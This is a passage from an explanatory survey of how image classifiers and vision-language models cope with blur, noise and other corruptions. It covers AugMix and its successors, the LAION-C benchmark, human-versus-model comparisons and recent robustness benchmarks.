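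How much training with noise helps depends partly on the spatial frequency of the distortion. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), it helps mainly with high-frequency distortions, and adding the noise only in patches avoids a loss of accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained networks coped worse with fog and low contrast, which are mostly low-frequency distortions. A network for unpredictable conditions therefore needs more varied training than noise alone.

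### AugMix step by step

AugMix varies the training pictures without using noise, blur, or changes to contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, so that the test distortions stay unfamiliar to the model. It processes each training picture x as follows.

1. It picks up to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it, or reducing the number of brightness levels, and applies them one after another. The strength of each operation is random too. This sequence is a chain.
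2. It runs three such chains, each starting from the original picture, to get three altered copies.
3. It averages the copies with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
4. It mixes this average with the original, using a random number m between 0 and 1:

   x_mix = m · x + (1 − m) · Σᵢ wᵢ · chainᵢ(x)

5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 to make a second mixture.
6. It runs the original and both mixtures through the network and adjusts the weights to lower

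   loss = −log p₀(correct label) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

Here p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, and λ sets the importance of the second term. That term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the three answers disagree. If M is their average, then

JS = ⅓ [KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M)], with KL(p‖M) = Σ p · log(p/M)

where the last sum runs over the classes. Suppose the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for the original and 0.6 for both mixtures, with "dog" taking the rest. M is then 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and the divergence is 0.054. It would be zero if the network gave the same probabilities for all three pictures. The correct label appears only in the first term, so the mixtures affect training only by pushing the network to answer consistently.

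A long chain of alterations can make a picture unrecognisable. Mixing solves this problem because the mixture contains many alterations but stays fairly close to the original.

The row of eight pixels from the first section shows what the mixing does to an edge. Suppose the three chains shift the row right by one pixel, left by one and right by two, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and m is 0.5.

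| Picture | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original | 100 100 100 100 200 200 200 200 |
| Average of the three chains | 100 100 100 140 140 180 200 200 |
| Final mixture | 100 100 100 120 170 190 200 200 |

The sharp edge has become a ramp, much as it would under blur. Mintun and colleagues warned about this similarity, and it may explain part of AugMix's success on the blurs in the benchmarks.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on four network designs. On CIFAR-10-C, it cut average error from 29.0% to 12.5% and helped with every distortion at every severity. Mixup, an older method that blends pairs of different training pictures, cut the average error to 23.5%, and adversarial training cut it to 27.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, a version with 100 classes, AugMix cut average error from 55.6% to 38.3%.

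### Successors to AugMix

AugMix needs three passes through the network for every training picture. *Puzzle Mix* (2020) replaces AugMix's consistency term with a combination of two AugMix pictures, which takes two passes. In its tests on CIFAR-100-C, AugMix lowered the error from 49.1% to 32.2%, and the combination lowered it by another 2.3 points.

*AugMax* (2021) keeps AugMix's random operations but combines them adversarially, so that the network trains on mixtures that are difficult for it. Other successors change what they mix, and Yang and colleagues sort them into methods that work on a picture's style, spatial layout or frequencies. The methods listed in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) include NoisyMix, which adds noise to both the picture and the network's internal features, and AFA, which adds waves of particular spatial frequencies.

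DeepAugment works well with AugMix. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) reports that both improve robustness across the whole range of frequencies, which noise training doesn't do. DeepAugment distorts pictures by disrupting a network built to compress or enlarge them, and it can do this before training starts.

### How large are the gains?

The table compares these methods with the selectivity penalty and with recalculated batch-normalization statistics. The last column gives the share of the original errors that each method removed.

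| Method | Network and test | Accuracy on distorted images | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity penalty (α = −2) | ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet-C | 13.5% to 17% | 3.5 | 4% |
| AugMix | Four networks, CIFAR-10-C | 71.0% to 87.5% | 16.5 | 57% |
| AugMix | Four networks, CIFAR-100-C | 44.4% to 61.7% | 17.3 | 31% |
| AugMix | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 41.9% to 50.8% | 8.9 | 15% |
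| DeepAugment and AugMix | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 41.9% to 59.0% | 17.1 | 29% |
| New batch-normalization statistics | ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 39.2% to 50.7% | 11.5 | 19% |
| Training on the tested salt-and-pepper noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 25% to 91% | 66 | 88% |
| Training on the tested blur | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 20% to over 80% | over 60 | over 75% |

Training on the same distortion used in testing improves robustness by far the most, but it solves an easier problem because the distortion is known in advance.

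The other rows are not directly comparable either, because the networks and pictures differ. AugMix removed more than half of the errors on CIFAR-10-C but only 15% on ImageNet-C, so the test matters as much as the method. The ranking also depends on the measure. The selectivity penalty ranks lowest by points gained and by errors removed, but it raised accuracy by 26% of its original value, while AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 21%. The penalty's 26% is high mainly because its baseline was so low, and its gain is probably the smallest here in practical terms.

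A fair comparison would require training the same ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet with the penalty, with AugMix, and with both. If adding the penalty to AugMix did not improve robustness further, the two methods would probably be correcting the same weakness.

### Training sets from the web

Networks can also learn about blur and noise from training pictures that already contain them. This may be why the ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures scored so well on ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that a high score no longer shows that a network can generalise to new distortions, as it did when networks were trained on clean photographs. LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, contains many examples of blur, noise and compression, so a network trained on it may score well only because it has learned those distortions.

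They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures. For a new benchmark, also called LAION-C, they designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each a different photograph of roughly the right colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture in short strokes.
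- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

To measure how unfamiliar each benchmark is, Li and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. A CLIP network turns every picture into a list of features. The distance then compares the means (μ) and covariances (Σ) of those features in two collections:

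FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the distance is zero if the means and covariances match. The distance was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

LAION-C therefore looks less like LAION on average, but a network can learn a distortion from just a few similar pictures. The Fréchet distance also depends on what the pictures show.

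Li and colleagues also compared 58 models on the two benchmarks, with the classes merged into 16 groups. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while LAION-C still separated the models clearly. They treat LAION-C's greater difficulty as another sign that its distortions are new to the models, but a distortion can be familiar and still difficult. At the highest severity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, which would be hard for any model.

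The two benchmarks still rank models similarly. For 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.66, so the benchmarks put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Models that score higher on ImageNet-C therefore tend to cope better with unfamiliar distortions, even if their scores overstate how well they generalise.

The strongest part of the argument is the finding that LAION contains many distorted pictures. Removing those pictures and retraining a network would test the argument directly. If the network then did much worse on ImageNet-C but no worse on LAION-C, exposure to distorted pictures would explain the original network's robustness on ImageNet-C.

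Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large vision transformer on 336,000 pictures with the same distortions as LAION-C, to check that the test pictures still contained enough information to be recognised. Its average accuracy on the distorted pictures rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. As with noise on CIFAR-10, training on the exact distortions recovered most of the lost accuracy.

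### Web-trained models still fail on strong blur and noise

Blur and noise still harm models trained on web pictures. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports CLIP's accuracy for each distortion in ImageNet-C. The averages below for the three types of noise and four types of blur come from its figures.

| | Noise | Blur | Brightness | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
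| CLIP | 13.7% | 22.9% | 55.0% | 25.7% |
| CLIP with adaptation during testing | 14.0% | 23.1% | 56.6% | 26.3% |

Such studies often use only the highest severity, so these numbers shouldn't be compared with ResNet-50's average over five severities. Noise and blur are much harder for CLIP than brightness changes, and the adaptation barely helped with either.

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues found an even steeper fall on small pictures. The accuracy of their DCBM, a concept model built on CLIP, fell from 76% on clean pictures to 63% under the mildest motion blur and 9% under the strongest. Under Gaussian noise, it fell to 57% at the mildest level and 3% at the strongest. They label these results CIFAR-10, but guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the pictures may come from CIFAR-100.

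The problem also affects other encoders. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday change, including JPEG compression and changes of brightness and contrast. It measured how much each change altered a model's internal description of a picture and concluded that the models were generally not robust. The measurements also predicted how much accuracy a classifier using these descriptions would lose. Fine-tuning made the descriptions more stable without making them less useful.

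### Are networks now better than people?

In a 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues showed people distorted pictures for a fifth of a second each and collected 82,880 answers over twelve experiments. People were much more accurate than ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet under noise and blur, and slightly more accurate when contrast was low. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every picture as a bottle.

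Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on LAION-C with 19 people, who each classified 600 pictures. The table gives the accuracy of the best person and of EVA-G, the model with the highest overall score. EVA-G is a large vision transformer trained on about 30 million images.

| Distortion | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Glitched | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Vertical lines | 55.3% | 53.6% |
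| Luminance checkerboard | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Average | 55.2% | 67.5% |

EVA-G's average is higher than the 55.2% average of the best human results, which come from different people because each person saw only two of the six distortions. The average person scored 47.0%. The best person still beat EVA-G on three distortions, though other models came closer on these, and one reached 58.2% on vertical lines. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged only 19.9%, so models have improved since 2018.

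People and models also made different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two observers agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If one is right 55% of the time and the other 67%, they would agree about 52% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 65% of pictures, κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.28. The highest values between models and people were about 0.45; a value of 1 would mean they made mistakes on exactly the same pictures. Li and colleagues suspect that models use the background when stickers hide the object. Only one person saw each picture, so the experiment couldn't measure how often two people make the same mistakes, which would be the natural comparison.

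LAION-C contains neither blur nor noise, so it doesn't settle the question for them. The best evidence on those comes from *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), in which Shen, Hu and colleagues tested 7,718 people online with 14 distortions, mostly noises and blurs.

Instead of using five severities, Shen and colleagues covered the whole range from an intact picture to one with no visible information left. They placed each picture on this range with a standard measure of how much visual information survives a distortion. ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise covers only 44% of the range and includes almost no mild cases. For every distortion they drew one curve of accuracy for people and one for each network, and calculated

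HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under people's curve)

A score of 1 means that a network is at least as accurate as people at every strength.

None of the 21 networks matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. The three best networks outperformed people under Gaussian noise only after the noise had destroyed more than 85% of the visual information. One of the three, DINOv2, led the ImageNet-C rankings at the time.

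People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second in this study, compared with 2.5 seconds in the LAION-C experiment, so longer viewing time can't explain why they did better here. The distortions probably explain the difference, and the choice of models may too, since Shen and colleagues didn't test EVA-G. As of 2024, people still seemed to be better at recognising blurred objects, but newer models may have closed the gap.

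Targeted training can narrow the gap considerably. Shen and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures with distortions from the full range. Its score rose from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur and from 0.64 to 0.83 for median blur, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. People reacted almost the same way to four kinds of noise, while most networks coped better with uniform than with Gaussian noise. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn the details of a particular noise.

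### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words. It usually passes features from an image encoder to a language model, so distortion can harm the answer even when the language model reasons well. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 openly available models with 49 kinds of image change at up to three severities, for a total of 133 settings. The main results cover nine of the models.

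Most settings did little harm. On MMBench, a test with general questions about pictures, accuracy fell by 1.7 to 3.5 points averaged over all settings, depending on the model. But mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. Enlarging the picture with a crude resampling method could lower it by up to 34 points. Strong shot noise reduced Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1.

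Removing the picture lowered accuracy on MMBench by 46.7 points on average, so mild glass blur took away about a sixth of the benefit of seeing it. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, removing the picture lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points, so a model that doesn't use the picture can look very robust on that test. Qwen3-VL-4B even scored slightly higher on distorted pictures than on clean ones.

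Surprisingly, glass blur did less harm at higher severities. Saxena and colleagues suggest that rearranging nearby pixels disturbs the patches that vision transformers divide a picture into. This could explain why glass blur is harmful, but not why more of it does less harm. The severity levels may be in the wrong order, since glass blur has several settings, such as how far and how often pixels move. Researchers could check this by measuring how much visual information survives at each level, as Shen and colleagues did.

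Smaller reversals between severities may be due to chance. The researchers fixed the random settings for each picture, but they used only 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and a different set of questions could change a score by a point or two.

*Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xing, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that distorting a picture sometimes improves a model's answers. The table gives accuracy on MathVista, which has mathematical questions about pictures, and on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs.

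| Pictures | LLaVA-v1.5, MathVista | LLaVA-v1.5, TextVQA | Qwen-2.5-VL, MathVista | Qwen-2.5-VL, TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23.3% | 58.2% | 61.6% | 77.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 24.2% | 56.5% | 57.5% | 65.5% |
| Motion blur | 24.4% | 54.3% | 56.6% | 61.4% |
| Defocus blur | 24.4% | 54.1% | 56.5% | 54.2% |

LLaVA's gain on MathVista is about one point, which could be chance, because a score near 24% has a standard error of 1.4 points even with a thousand questions. Qwen, the newer and much stronger model, did worse under noise and blur on every test in the study. Xing and colleagues also found that LLaVA concentrated its attention on fewer parts of distorted pictures, which they think could help it ignore irrelevant details. They may be right, but a model that answers fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly probably makes little use of the picture even without distortion.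 Blur clearly makes models worse at reading text.

They also restored the pictures with other neural networks before showing them to the models, and concluded that restoration often fails. Some of those results look like the product of software faults. After restoration, Qwen scored exactly 0.00 on ScienceQA's picture questions for all five distortions, and LLaVA-v1.5 scored exactly 31.0 on another test for all five. On text reading, where the results look more plausible, restoration raised Qwen's accuracy from 61.4% to 70.3% under motion blur and from 65.5% to 69.3% under noise, but did not help with defocus blur.

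Phones and other small devices often need compressed models, which store each weight with fewer bits. One of the two models in Erol's blur test was a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy fell from 100% to 97%. A 16-bit version stayed at 97% on the same pictures. Erol takes this as a sign that compression makes models more sensitive. However, the test used only pictures that the 4-bit version had answered correctly before they were blurred, so its score could not rise, and the two versions were equally accurate on the blurred pictures.

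None of these tests includes the leading proprietary models of late 2026. The most recent proprietary models tested are GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 54.1% and 50.2% on LAION-C, close to the best human scores. Both date from 2024, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

Researchers are now applying the idea of training with noise inside vision-language models. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, distort the features that the image encoder sends to the language model. They hide some features completely and mix others with Gaussian noise:

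z′ = (1 − τ) · z + τ · ε

Here z is the clean feature, ε is the noise, and τ is a random number that sets the noise's strength. The model must reconstruct the clean features in one of its middle layers while it learns to answer questions. The extra steps apply only during training, so the finished model runs as fast as before. Parikh and colleagues report higher accuracy than with ordinary training under moderate and severe distortions, including noise and blur, even though the training never distorted the pictures themselves.
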